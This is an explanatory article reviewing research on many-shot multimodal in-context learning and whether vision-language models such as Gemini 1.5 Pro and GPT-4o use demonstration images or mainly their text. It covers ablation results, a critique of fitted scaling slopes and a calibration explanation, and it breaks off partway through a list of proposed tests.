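# Whether many-shot multimodal prompting of long-context frontier models escapes text dominance

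## What are many-shot multimodal prompting and text dominance?

Many-shot multimodal prompting means giving a vision-language model (a program that takes images and text and produces text) a hundred or more worked examples in one prompt, each with an image and a correct answer. Text dominance is the finding, from studies that used far fewer examples, that most of the examples' effect on the model's answers came from their text and little came from their images. Both terms are used in research on in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt improve a model's performance on a task without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

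Each worked example is a demonstration, or shot. The image and question that the model must answer after them form the query. A prompt for sorting tomato leaves could run as follows, with the photographs described in italics:

> *A leaf with dark concentric rings.* Disease: early blight. *A leaf with grey, wet-looking patches.* Disease: late blight. *An unmarked green leaf.* Disease: healthy. *The leaf to diagnose.* Disease:

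The model continues the text after the last colon. Without the three demonstrations, this prompt would be zero-shot. A prompt with a handful of demonstrations is few-shot, and one with roughly a hundred or more is many-shot.

### How images enter the prompt

A language model processes tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. For an image, a vision encoder first turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, and a connecting module then converts the grid into visual tokens. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes the DeepMind model that the early few-shot research built on. Its connecting module compresses every image to 64 visual tokens, which reach the language model separately from the text. Many later models place the visual tokens in the same sequence as the words, often hundreds of them per image. The images then leave less room for text in the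 context window, the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once.

The size of the context window mattered because it limits how many demonstrations fit in a prompt. If an image takes 500 tokens and its question and answer take another 30, a window of 4,000 tokens holds seven demonstrations, a window of 128,000 (OpenAI's GPT-4o) holds about 240, and a window of a million (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) holds close to 1,900. The actual number of tokens per image varies with the model and the resolution, but these figures are the right order of magnitude.

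Flamingo worked at a much smaller scale. Alayrac and colleagues trained it on web pages with at most five images per sequence and tested it with up to 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the largest version scored 56.3% without demonstration images and 67.6% with 32 full demonstrations. The lower figure, which they call zero-shot, comes from prompts with two text-only examples, so the model already had some information about the answer format. The demonstrations plainly helped, but the scores alone don't show which part of them was responsible.

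### What a demonstration can supply

The leaf prompt gives the model at least five kinds of information. It sets the answer format, which is a short disease name rather than a full sentence. It shows which labels are possible, which rules out "powdery mildew". With more demonstrations, it would also show how often each label occurs. If 70 of 100 leaves are healthy, "healthy" is a good guess even without looking at the query. The images show what photographs in this domain look like, for instance close-ups of single leaves under greenhouse light. The prompt also pairs images with labels, so a model could infer that rings go with early blight and wet patches with late blight.

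The text of the demonstrations conveys the format, label set and label frequencies, so a model could still learn these if every image were blank. Learning what images in the domain look like requires the images but not their labels, and only learning which images go with which labels requires both. Text dominance is the claim that the textual information, including the wording of any questions, accounts for most of the effect of demonstrations. The contrary claim, demonstration-image use, is that the answer depends on what the demonstration images show and on which label each one carries.

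The list also suggests how to test the claim. Each demonstration consists of an image I, a question T and a response R. Blanking or deleting I removes both the look of the domain and the pairing between the image and its text, while swapping in an image from another demonstration removes only the pairing.

### The few-shot studies

Two groups ran such tests on open models based on Flamingo's design. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) replicated Flamingo with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which averaged 80 to 89% of Flamingo's performance. *OBELICS* (2023) introduced IDEFICS, two models with 9 and 80 billion parameters, to show the value of a new dataset of 141 million web pages with interleaved images and text.

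Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, tested seven models from these two families on VQAv2, OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge), GQA (questions that need visual reasoning) and captioning of COCO photographs. They drew demonstrations at random, then deleted the demonstration images, replaced them with pure white ones, or deleted only the query image. The table gives scores with 16 demonstrations. Captioning scores are CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions that can exceed 100; the rest are percentages of correct answers.

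| Model and task | Zero-shot | 16 intact demonstrations | Demonstration images deleted | Demonstration images blank | Query image deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B, VQAv2 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 38.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, OK-VQA | 37.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 23.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, GQA | 34.0 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 31.2 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, COCO | 79.5 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 4.9 |
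| IDEFICS-9B, VQAv2 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 39.7 |
| IDEFICS-9B, OK-VQA | 44.8 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| IDEFICS-9B, GQA | 36.5 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| IDEFICS-9B, COCO | 48.6 | 103.0 | 85.8 | 95.5 | 3.1 |

On OK-VQA, OpenFlamingo did slightly better without the demonstration images than with them. Chen and colleagues concluded that multimodal in-context learning depends mainly on text and that the demonstration images barely matter.

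The IDEFICS rows support a weaker claim. On VQAv2, demonstrations added only 4.3 points, and with blank images the score fell from 56.9 to 55.0, leaving a little over half of that gain. On the other three tasks, IDEFICS kept between 75 and 86% of its gain. Text still accounted for most of the gain, but "barely" is too strong. The captioning row also shows that the method of removing images matters. Deleting them lowered the score by 17 points and blanking them lowered it by 7, although both remove everything the pictures show. Deletion also changes the prompt's layout, which seems to cause part of the drop.

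Chen and colleagues then left the images in place and corrupted the text. Replacing the answers with random English words reduced accuracy to zero or close to it, as would be expected if the model copies the kind of answer it finds in the prompt. Mismatched questions lowered OpenFlamingo-9B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 53.5% to 27.9% with 16 demonstrations and to 20.0% with 32. They also tried replacing each answer with another answer to the same question, so that a photograph of three books might be labelled "5", which is wrong but still a number. This lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for OpenFlamingo-9B and 0.8 points for IDEFICS-9B.

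One result in their appendix suggests the opposite. When the demonstrations paired images with the wrong captions, IDEFICS-9B's captioning score fell from 103.0 to 52.7 at 16 demonstrations. The captions were still normal text, so a model that ignored the demonstration images could not have reacted to the mismatch. OpenFlamingo-9B lost two points in the same test.

Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, made this exception a main finding. They worked chiefly with IDEFICS-9B, on twelve datasets, and added classification, where the model must name the object in a picture. CIFAR-100 has 100 such classes and ImageNet 1,000. Besides deleting the demonstration images they swapped them for random images from the same dataset. These are their scores at 16 demonstrations:

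| Model and task | Intact | Images deleted | Images swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-9B, VQAv2 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| IDEFICS-9B, OK-VQA | 42.6 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| IDEFICS-9B, COCO captions | 103.7 | 78.0 | 28.4 |
| IDEFICS-9B, CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 39.2 | 6.7 |
| IDEFICS-9B, ImageNet | 23.9 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, COCO captions | 96.5 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, ImageNet | 18.7 | 20.9 | 6.2 |

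On visual questions, the results match those of Chen and colleagues. Images add a point or two, while using a random question in each demonstration lowers the score by 9.5 points on average. In classification, by contrast, demonstrations without images left IDEFICS at about its zero-shot score, which makes sense because a bare class name carries little information. In captioning, the text alone raised the score 31 points over zero-shot, and the images added another 20. The text may help this much because, as *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) argues, a model can write a good caption by imitating the style of the demonstrated ones, without deeply understanding the images that accompany them.

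Swapped images did far more harm than missing ones, and the harm grew with the number of demonstrations. With swapped images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 20.1% at four shots to 4.8% at 32. In the captioning version of this test, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that IDEFICS overused the most common phrases in the dataset, as if the mismatch had made its captions independent of the picture. This is evidence that the pairing affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much a correct pairing helps, because wrong pairs can mislead a model that would have done well enough with none. The column for deleted images is a better guide to the size of that benefit, and its classification figures are 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 7 on ImageNet.

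In the last row of the table, deleting the images raises OpenFlamingo's ImageNet score, but swapping them cuts it by two thirds. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues describe the model as largely unaffected by changes in the images, which fits the deletion result but not the swapping result. A study that only deleted images would have missed the model's dependence on them.

In both studies, the demonstration images also affected scores by determining which demonstrations entered the prompt. Scores usually rose when the researchers retrieved demonstrations whose images resembled the query image instead of drawing them at random, and they mostly stayed up after the researchers deleted the retrieved images from the prompt. On CIFAR-100, retrieval raised IDEFICS-9B's score from 49.7% to 75.7%, and the model still reached 69.7% without the retrieved images. Demonstrations with similar images were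 likely to carry the right label for the query, and Bertini Baldassini and colleagues trace much of the gain to majority voting among those labels and to copying of the most recent one.

### What masked cross-attention does

Chen and colleagues partly blame the architecture. In Flamingo, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, text tokens draw information from visual tokens through cross-attention layers added to the language model. A mask in these layers gives each text token access only to the image just before it, so the words of the query have direct access only to the query image.

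A demonstration image can still affect the answer indirectly. Its content first passes into the text tokens of its own demonstration, such as "early blight" in the leaf example. The ordinary self-attention layers, which connect text tokens with one another, can then carry it to the words of the query. Anything the model retains about the rings on the first leaf therefore has to fit into its internal representation of a few words. Alayrac and colleagues chose the mask because it let a model trained on five images accept 32 demonstrations and worked better in their tests than direct access to all earlier images.

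Chen and colleagues tested how much information travels along the longer route by hiding the visual tokens of the demonstration images and comparing the model's last-layer state with its normal one. The cosine similarity between the two states stayed at around 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Hiding the query image changed the state much more.

The mask cannot be the whole explanation, because IDEFICS has it and still reacts sharply to swapped images. Qwen-VL, an open model without the mask, showed a pattern similar to OpenFlamingo's when Chen and colleagues tested it. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues suspect the training data, because OpenFlamingo was trained on a collection with shorter texts and many duplicate images, and IDEFICS on the cleaner pages of *OBELICS*. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their language model and vision encoder, and none of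 these studies varied one factor at a time.

### Two ways to use an image

Deleting the query image ruins performance in every row of the first table, and captioning falls to almost nothing, so these models do use the query image. But a model can recognise late blight in the query leaf from what it learned in training and take only the list of permitted names from the demonstrations, without using their images. Its accuracy may rise with every added demonstration, but it would still be text-dominant, because a model escapes text dominance only if it uses the demonstration images.

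The few-shot studies do not show what happens at larger scale, because both tested at most 32 demonstrations and models of at most 9 billion parameters. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues asked for tests on GPT-4V and Gemini. Sixteen random demonstrations also give the pairing of images with labels little chance to matter, because with 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes, the query's own class appears among them less than 2% of the time. Several hundred demonstrations of a task with ten classes show each class dozens of times. They also convey the label frequencies far more exactly, so both the visual and the textual explanations become more plausible. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro do improve on many tasks at that scale, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) still describes genuine visual in-context learning in current models as contested.

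Suppose a model's accuracy rises as the number of demonstrations increases from zero to several hundred. To test for text dominance, we can blank the demonstration images or swap them with one another, keep the text, label order and query image unchanged, and measure how much of the gain disappears. If nearly all of it remains, text dominance holds for many-shot prompting too, however well the model processes the query.

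## How much do GPT-4o and Gemini gain from hundreds of demonstrations?

Across ten image classification datasets, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained about 17 percentage points on average from a prompt with no demonstrations to the best-performing prompt size. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) reported these gains after extending multimodal prompts from a few dozen demonstrations to almost 2,000. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The study's design is still useful because it rules out some of the textual explanations that the few-shot studies left open.

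### The datasets and the prompt

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered the ten classification datasets. A later version raised the total to 14 by adding two sets of questions about satellite and radiology images and two tasks in which the model must give the coordinates of a bridge or a lung lesion. It also added two open models.

Jiang and colleagues drew the demonstrations and the test images at random, with the same number from every class. Exact balance was impossible for CheXpert because each of its chest X-rays can show several diseases. On a balanced task with four classes, a model that ignored the query image would be right one time in four, whatever it had learned from the demonstrations about label frequencies.

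The models had little to gain from copying the format of the demonstrations either. Each demonstration consisted of an image, an instruction to use the specified format, the question "What is in the image above?", the full list of permitted labels and the correct label. The query included the same question and list, plus a template for the answer and a confidence score. The zero-shot prompt also contained the list and the template, so it supplied the possible answers and the layout without any demonstrations. In the few-shot tests by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the models seemed to learn what kind of answer to give from the demonstrated answers.

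At Google's 2024 prices, one question with 810 demonstrations from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, cost $1.84, which implies about 325 tokens per demonstration. Jiang and colleagues therefore placed up to 50 queries after the same demonstrations in a single request, which cut the cost to about four cents per query. Their scaling results come from these batches, in which the model receives other unlabelled test images alongside the one it is classifying. Even a batched prompt without demonstrations therefore gives the model some information about the domain.

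### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten classification datasets. "Best" is the highest score at any number of demonstrations.

| Dataset and task | Classes | Demonstrations available | Test images | GPT-4o zero-shot | GPT-4o best | Gemini 1.5 Pro zero-shot | Gemini 1.5 Pro best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, land use in satellite images | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 55.37 | 84.23 | 36.24 | 74.16 |
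| HAM10000, skin disease | 7 | 805 | 210 | 34.93 | 53.59 | 33.33 | 56.46 |
| FIVES, eye disease | 4 | 400 | 120 | 31.67 | 37.50 | 25.83 | 55.00 |
| TerraIncognita, animal species | 9 | 1,035 | 270 | 29.26 | 59.26 | 59.63 | 66.67 |
| Oxford Pets, breeds | 35 | 1,750 | 700 | 83.14 | 94.14 | 85.29 | 97.43 |
| DrugOOD Assay, drug binding | 2 | 1,600 | 200 | 50.00 | 55.00 | 48.00 | 55.50 |

Gemini's largest gain was on EuroSAT, where it went from 36% to 74%. On FIVES, a set of retinal photographs, Gemini rose from chance level to 55%, while GPT-4o gained less than six points. On TerraIncognita, GPT-4o gained 30 points and Gemini gained seven.

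DrugOOD Assay was close to a failure for both models. The task is to predict from a picture of a molecule whether it will bind, and both models started at about 50%, which is chance. Gemini peaked at 40 demonstrations and GPT-4o at 50, and hundreds more brought no further gain. In most of the other tasks, the class names (a breed of dog, a kind of land use) refer to things the models had probably seen in training, but here they would have had to learn what a binding molecule looks like almost entirely from the demonstrations. It may also be that no model could do this task well from pictures, so the failure is weak evidence that the models cannot learn new visual categories in context.

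The gain on FIVES cannot come from label frequencies, because the classes are balanced. Gemini must have become better at telling the query images apart, or at turning differences it already detected into the right answers. The second possibility is calibration. For example, the zero-shot model might answer "glaucoma" for almost every photograph even though its internal representation partly separates the diseases. A long run of evenly mixed labels might remove that bias and raise accuracy, even if the model took nothing from the demonstration images.

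### How the scores grew

Gemini's accuracy rose roughly log-linearly on nine of the ten classification datasets, meaning that each tenfold increase in demonstrations added about the same number of points. On eight of the 14 datasets, including EuroSAT, FIVES and Oxford Pets, accuracy was still rising at the largest prompt. On the other six, it peaked earlier and then stayed level or fell slightly.

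Most of the gain on the three datasets with the steepest rises came after the first few demonstrations. With one demonstration per class, Gemini gained about 7 points on both HAM10000 and EuroSAT. Longer prompts added another 16 points on HAM10000 and 31 on EuroSAT. On FIVES, 20 demonstrations (five per class) added only about 2 points, and longer prompts added another 27. A handful of demonstrations is enough to teach a model the answer format and the class names, and these prompts already stated both. The later gains must have another source, such as the pairing of images with labels or a bias that fades slowly as the prompt includes more balanced labels.

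GPT-4o improved less steadily than Gemini. On many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply with the first demonstrations and recovered only as the prompt grew. On UCMerced (satellite images of 21 kinds of land use), Oxford Pets and DTD (47 kinds of texture), it fell far before peaking at the largest prompt. Testing only up to the low point would have suggested that demonstrations harm GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the drop. It is hard to explain if demonstrations simply supply useful information about labels and format, since a few correct examples should then do no harm. GPT-4o's smaller context window and frequent timeouts also kept its prompts shorter than Gemini's, so the two "best" columns do not compare the models at equal numbers of demonstrations.

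The prompt's wording mattered little. Jiang and colleagues repeated the Gemini experiment on HAM10000 and EuroSAT with three versions of the question and found the same log-linear rise each time.

### The data-efficiency slope

To compare the models' rates of improvement, Jiang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each curve:

> accuracy(N) = accuracy(0) + b · log₁₀(N + 1)

N is the number of demonstrations, and adding 1 makes the logarithm zero when there are none. The line must start at the zero-shot score, so the fit determines only the slope b, the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in N + 1. If x is log₁₀(N + 1) and g is the gain over zero-shot at each prompt size, the least-squares slope is the sum of x·g divided by the sum of x², which gives large prompts the most weight.

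For Gemini on HAM10000, accuracy(0) is 33.33 and b is 6.94. The line predicts 39.6% at seven demonstrations, 47.2% at 99 and 53.5% at 805. Gemini scored about 40% at seven, and its best score was 56.46%, so the line fits the data fairly well. The predicted gain per demonstration shrinks quickly. Going from 9 to 99 demonstrations adds 6.94 points, and gaining another 6.94 points takes 900 more demonstrations.

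The slope can mislead when the curve is not a straight line. GPT-4o's slope on Oxford Pets is −3.72, although its best score there is 11 points above zero-shot, because the curve is V-shaped and the fit averages over the low part.

Jiang and colleagues single out Gemini's slope on EuroSAT, 20.61, as especially high, but it is inconsistent with Gemini's scores. Gemini gained 37.92 points over 1,000 demonstrations, which works out to 37.92 / log₁₀(1,001), or about 12.6 points per tenfold increase. A slope of 20.61 would put Gemini at 57.7% with ten demonstrations and 98.1% with 1,000, but it scored about 43% and 74.16%. A least-squares line can run that far above both points only if other points lie well above the line. Because Gemini never exceeded 74.16%, those points would have to come from prompts with fewer than about 70 demonstrations. Gemini would then have been close to its final score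 very early, which contradicts a steady log-linear rise.

The same figure appears in the first version of the study, so it is not an error introduced in the revision. Gemini's slope of 4.36 on UCMerced has a similar but smaller problem, since it would give 105% accuracy at 1,470 demonstrations. GPT-4o's two steepest slopes, 20.50 on TerraIncognita and 19.40 on EuroSAT, also look too high, because at those rates it would reach its best scores after only about 30 demonstrations. These problems weaken the claim that Gemini learns faster per demonstration than GPT-4o. The accuracy scores in the table do not depend on the fit, so they are a safer basis for any comparison.

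### Two open models that gained nothing

Jiang and colleagues also tested two open models, Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, and compared them with Gemini on classification, visual question answering and localisation. The demonstrations improved Gemini's performance on all three kinds of task but helped neither open model.

This null result goes further than text dominance. The OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models in the few-shot studies gained from demonstrations, largely through their text, but these two models did not gain at all. Part of the reason may be that the zero-shot prompt already gave them the label list and the answer format, which left the text of the demonstrations with little to add. This would fit the few-shot findings, because a model that uses only the text of demonstrations should stop improving once the instructions supply the same information.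 But the curves would also be flat if the two models could not handle prompts with many images, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The result also does not hold for all open models. In tests with made-up labels in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the 3-billion-parameter open model Ministral 3 scored 34.4% with one demonstration per class and 85.4% with five.

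### How far the gains can be trusted

The "best" scores are somewhat too high because Jiang and colleagues picked the best number of demonstrations using the same test images on which they reported the result. If scores vary by chance from one prompt size to the next, the highest score will tend to be partly due to luck. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the number of demonstrations on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

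Chance can shift a score more when the test set is small. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the typical size of this shift, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Gemini's 55% on the 120 test images of FIVES has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 120), or 4.5 points. The standard error is 2.5 points for Gemini's best score on EuroSAT and 1.2 points for its best score on DTD. The test sets range from 100 images in Camelyon17 (tumour detection in tissue images) to 940 in DTD.

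Gemini's large gains are well outside this range. On FIVES, its gain from zero-shot to its best score is almost five standard errors, if we treat the two scores as independent. GPT-4o's gain of 5.83 points on the same dataset is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On DrugOOD, a model that guessed at random at eight prompt sizes would have a best score of about 55% on average. GPT-4o's best score was 55%, and Gemini's was 55.5%.

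Jiang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, recomputing the score on many random resamples of the test results. This accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not in the choice of demonstrations. A different random draw of demonstrations could change accuracy a good deal when there are only seven or ten, and presumably less when there are 800.

OpenAI and Google have not disclosed their training data, and several of these datasets had been public for years, so the models may also have been trained on the labelled images. Jiang and colleagues reply that zero-shot accuracy is far from perfect, which suggests otherwise, though they say they cannot be certain. This argument is weak for UCMerced, where both models scored about 91% without demonstrations. It is not decisive for the other datasets either, because a model can be trained on a dataset without memorising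 every label. Demonstrations might then help it identify the dataset, and part of the gain would come from memorisation.

The scaling experiment has no condition that removes the demonstration images or shuffles them among the labels, which is its most important gap for the question of text dominance. The curves therefore cannot show what accuracy would have been with the same 1,000 EuroSAT labels beside blank squares. A separate test on batched queries showed that unlabelled images alone can raise Gemini's accuracy, but the prompts in that test contained no true labels.

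An appendix reports a loosely comparable test on text-only medical exam questions. GPT-4 Turbo tended to improve with more demonstrations, while Gemini's accuracy varied without a clear trend, so a long prompt of correctly answered questions does not automatically help Gemini. But exam questions test knowledge that other questions can hardly supply, so this result is weak evidence about what Gemini takes from the text when it classifies images.

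### Later results with ordinary class names

A year later, *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) reported less favourable results on wildlife tasks. It tested two Gemini models, including Gemini Flash 2.0 from Google's lighter and cheaper line, and two open Qwen models, the larger with 72 billion parameters. The 164 tasks each had two balanced classes and included telling apart two species and judging an animal's age. The models received up to 300 labelled examples, or more, where a task had them. Accuracy rose with the first one to three demonstrations and levelled off after 10 to 30 on most kinds of task.

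For comparison, Stevens and colleagues gave the same kind of labelled sample to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, using numerical features from unmodified vision encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. Its accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, with no sign of a plateau. With ten examples, the classifier reached 70% on the species tasks using DINOv2 features, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 53%. On tasks about other attributes of appearance, also with ten examples, it reached 69% using features from the SigLIP encoder, while Gemini scored 58%.

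The support vector machine can learn only from images paired with labels, so its rising curve shows that the examples contain useful visual information that the language models failed to extract. Text dominance would also predict an early plateau, since a few demonstrations are enough to convey the format and the two possible answers. These results make the log-linear curves of Gemini 1.5 Pro look less like a general property of long-context models.

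However, the two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models, tasks and prompts. Some of the wildlife scores are also oddly low. Without demonstrations, Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 39% and the larger Qwen model 33% on the "gestalt" tasks, which concern qualities such as how good a photograph is. Random guessing between two balanced classes would give 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models misunderstood the labels or gave answers that the scoring program could not interpret. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) trace conflicting results in this field to such details of the test procedure, including how answers outside the list of classes are treated, and to errors in the datasets' labels.

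Results from 2026 are more favourable at small numbers of demonstrations. *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (Garosi, Farina and colleagues, 2026) found that, without examples, multimodal models trail CLIP, which matches images directly with class names. With a few demonstrations, they match or beat versions of CLIP that store the labelled examples and compare the query with them. This is encouraging because those versions rely on the example images, but the multimodal models may not reach the same accuracy in the same way. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that, in prompts with ten images, random demonstrations bring only modest gains, while demonstrations that resemble the query bring substantial ones.

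Such studies often keep the layout of the 2024 experiment. For example, the prompt in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) shows every demonstration image with its class name and ends with the query and a numbered list of the candidates. Real names make the test realistic, but they also let a model recognise the query from its training, so these scores leave the same doubt about the role of the demonstration images. *MMLongBench* (2025), which fits about 500 images into a 128,000-token prompt, avoids this problem by replacing the names with numbers, but that makes it a different kind of test.

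Open models now have room for many-shot prompts too. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) lists context windows of 131,000 tokens for Qwen3 VL 8B, 262,000 for Gemma 4 26B and 328,000 for Llama 4 Scout. At the 325 tokens per demonstration that Gemini's 2024 prices imply, these windows would hold roughly 400, 800 and 1,000 demonstrations, although each model encodes images differently. None of these later studies tests the successors of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the original datasets with ordinary class names and hundreds of demonstrations. The 74% on EuroSAT and 56% on HAM10000 were measured on a model from spring 2024 and do not indicate where a current model's curve would start or level off.

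## Could accuracy rise without the demonstration images, and how would one tell?

Accuracy can rise a lot without the demonstration images if the text of the demonstrations corrects a bias in the model's answers. This correction, called calibration, could in principle produce gains as large as Gemini's on EuroSAT and FIVES, while copying label frequencies or the answer format is too weak to do so. Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish calibration from learning from the image-label pairs. To tell them apart, researchers need to test prompts that alter the images, the labels or the pairing between them.

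### What label frequencies and format can add

Suppose a model ignores the query image and gives each label about as often as the demonstrations do. Let q₁ be the share of its answers that name class 1, and so on up to class K. If each class makes up 1/K of the test, its accuracy is

> q₁/K + q₂/K + … + q_K/K = 1/K

because the shares add up to 1. That is 10% on EuroSAT and 25% on FIVES, far below Gemini's best scores. Frequencies matter more when the test is uneven. In experiments on text classification, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that, on datasets with uneven classes, demonstrations with balanced labels gave lower accuracy than demonstrations with the natural frequencies.

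Format copying can only recover answers that the scoring program could not read. Jiang and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the zero-shot errors may have been correct answers in the wrong layout. But fixing the format can raise accuracy by at most the share of answers that were unreadable. It could fully explain Gemini's 38-point gain on EuroSAT only if at least 38% of the zero-shot answers were unreadable, or 51% if the recovered answers were right only as often as the readable ones. Jiang and colleagues describe such errors as rare, and when a model declined to answer, they repeated the query until it answered.

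### What removing a bias can add

Calibration is a stronger candidate because it lets the model use evidence from the query image that a bias had outweighed. A small example shows how much this can add. Two classes, A and B, are equally common, and the model compares them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Zero means they are equally likely, a positive value favours A and a negative one favours B.

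The query image shifts the log-odds by 1 unit, in the right direction 80% of the time. The model also has a standing bias of 2 units towards A, so without the image it gives A a probability of 88%. The table shows what happens to 100 queries.

| True class | Evidence from the query image | Number of queries | Evidence plus bias | Answer with the bias | Answer without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
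| A | +1 | 40 | +3 | A, right | A, right |
| A | −1 | 10 | +1 | A, right | B, wrong |
| B | −1 | 40 | +1 | A, wrong | B, right |
| B | +1 | 10 | +3 | A, wrong | A, wrong |

The model gets 50 queries right when the bias makes it always answer A, and 80 right without the bias. Accuracy rises by 30 points, about as much as Gemini gained on FIVES, although the model's visual ability has not improved and it has not used any of the demonstration images.

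In this example, accuracy jumps from 50% to 80% as soon as the bias drops below 1 unit. Real images vary in clarity, which smooths the curve. If the evidence follows a normal distribution centred on 1 unit in the right direction, and still points the right way 80% of the time, accuracy is about 60% with a bias of 2 units, 73% with a bias of 1 and 80% with none. A bias that fades slowly as balanced labels accumulate would therefore produce a steady rise over hundreds of demonstrations. Gemini's log-linear curves fit this explanation as well as they fit learning from images.

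Calibration cannot raise accuracy above what the evidence in the query image allows, which is 80% here. If calibration alone explains Gemini's 55% on FIVES, the model must already have been able to separate the four kinds of retinal photograph well enough to reach that score, even though its zero-shot score was at chance. That is possible, but it needs checking.

One check is to count how often each label appears in the zero-shot answers. On a balanced test, a biased model gives some labels far too often, and the counts should even out as accuracy rises. A more direct check is to correct the bias without demonstrations, by adjusting the probability of each label until the model gives all of them equally often. If this brings Gemini's zero-shot score on EuroSAT close to 74%, the demonstrations may have taught it nothing about satellite images. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* tested a related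 method, Calibrate Before Use, on two text models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, while keeping the demonstrations. Accuracy generally rose, and it depended less on whether the demonstrated labels were correct.

### Unlabelled images also raised Gemini's accuracy

Jiang and colleagues found a calibration effect when they put several queries in one request. Without any demonstrations, Gemini did much better on three datasets with the largest batch than with one query at a time. On two of these, TerraIncognita and UCMerced, they reproduced the effect in steps. They placed 49 other images before a single query, first all from one class and then a random sample from all classes. Finally, they added labels that Gemini had given these images, each in a separate zero-shot request. This borrows an idea from *Self-ICL* (2023), in which a model generates its own demonstrations. The table gives the change from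 a single query in percentage points.

| Images placed before the query | TerraIncognita | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| 49 unlabelled images of one class | +3.0 | −2.6 |
| 49 unlabelled images from all classes | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| 49 images from all classes with Gemini's own labels | +12.0 | +7.2 |

Jiang and colleagues call the first effect "domain calibration", since the model sees what pictures in the dataset look like. They call the additional effect of mixing the classes "class calibration". The self-generated labels added 5.5 points on TerraIncognita and 2.7 on UCMerced. Together, the steps brought accuracy close to that of a full batch of 50 queries.

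None of these prompts contained a true label, yet Gemini's accuracy on TerraIncognita rose by 12 points, so the model already had much of the ability it needed but did not use it with the single-query prompt. The result also complicates the contrast between text and images, because the model must have taken something from the unlabelled images themselves, unless a longer prompt helps whatever it contains. Testing 49 blank or unrelated pictures would have settled this, but Jiang and colleagues did not do so. Their prompt also stated that the images came from the same dataset.

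The one-class results are too small to be strong evidence, because the standard error of a single score is about 3 points on TerraIncognita (270 test images) and about 1.5 points on UCMerced (420). The totals of 12.0 and 7.2 points are more reliable. But Jiang and colleagues tested only Gemini, on two datasets where batching had consistently helped, so the experiment is weak evidence about EuroSAT, FIVES or HAM10000, where Gemini gained most from real demonstrations.

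### Did the zero-shot scores already include this gain?

Jiang and colleagues state that their scaling results use batched queries, but they never give the batch size for the zero-shot scores. If they measured the zero-shot scores in batches, those scores already include part of the calibration that batching provides, and the demonstrations added a further gain. If they used single queries, some of the apparent many-shot gain may come from batching rather than from the demonstrations.

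The baselines were probably batched. Gemini's zero-shot score on TerraIncognita in the main results is 59.63%. If this came from single queries, batching would add about 12 points and raise it to 71.6%, well above the best many-shot score of 66.67%. Gemini would then have done worse with hundreds of correct labels than with none. This is possible, but it is more likely that 59.63% is already the batched score and that Gemini scored about 48% on single queries. UCMerced does not settle the question, because adding 7.2 points for batching to its zero-shot score gives 98.4%, almost exactly the best many-shot score of 98.57%.

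Calibration matters a great deal on both datasets under either reading. If the baselines were batched, Gemini's best many-shot score on TerraIncognita was about 19 points higher than its score on a single query without demonstrations, and 63% of that gain required no true labels. On UCMerced the gain was about 15 points, and half of it required no true labels. If the baselines came from single queries, images without true labels could account for all of the reported gain on both datasets.

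### Tests that separate the explanations

Five changes to a many-shot prompt would help distinguish the explanations. Each leaves the query unchanged, except that using arbitrary labels also requires a new list of permitted answers.

- **Blank images.** A blank picture of the same size replaces each demonstration image, so the prompt keeps its length.
- **Shuffled pairs.** The images change places with one another, so most end up beside the wrong label. Moving the images instead of the labels leaves the text identical word for word.
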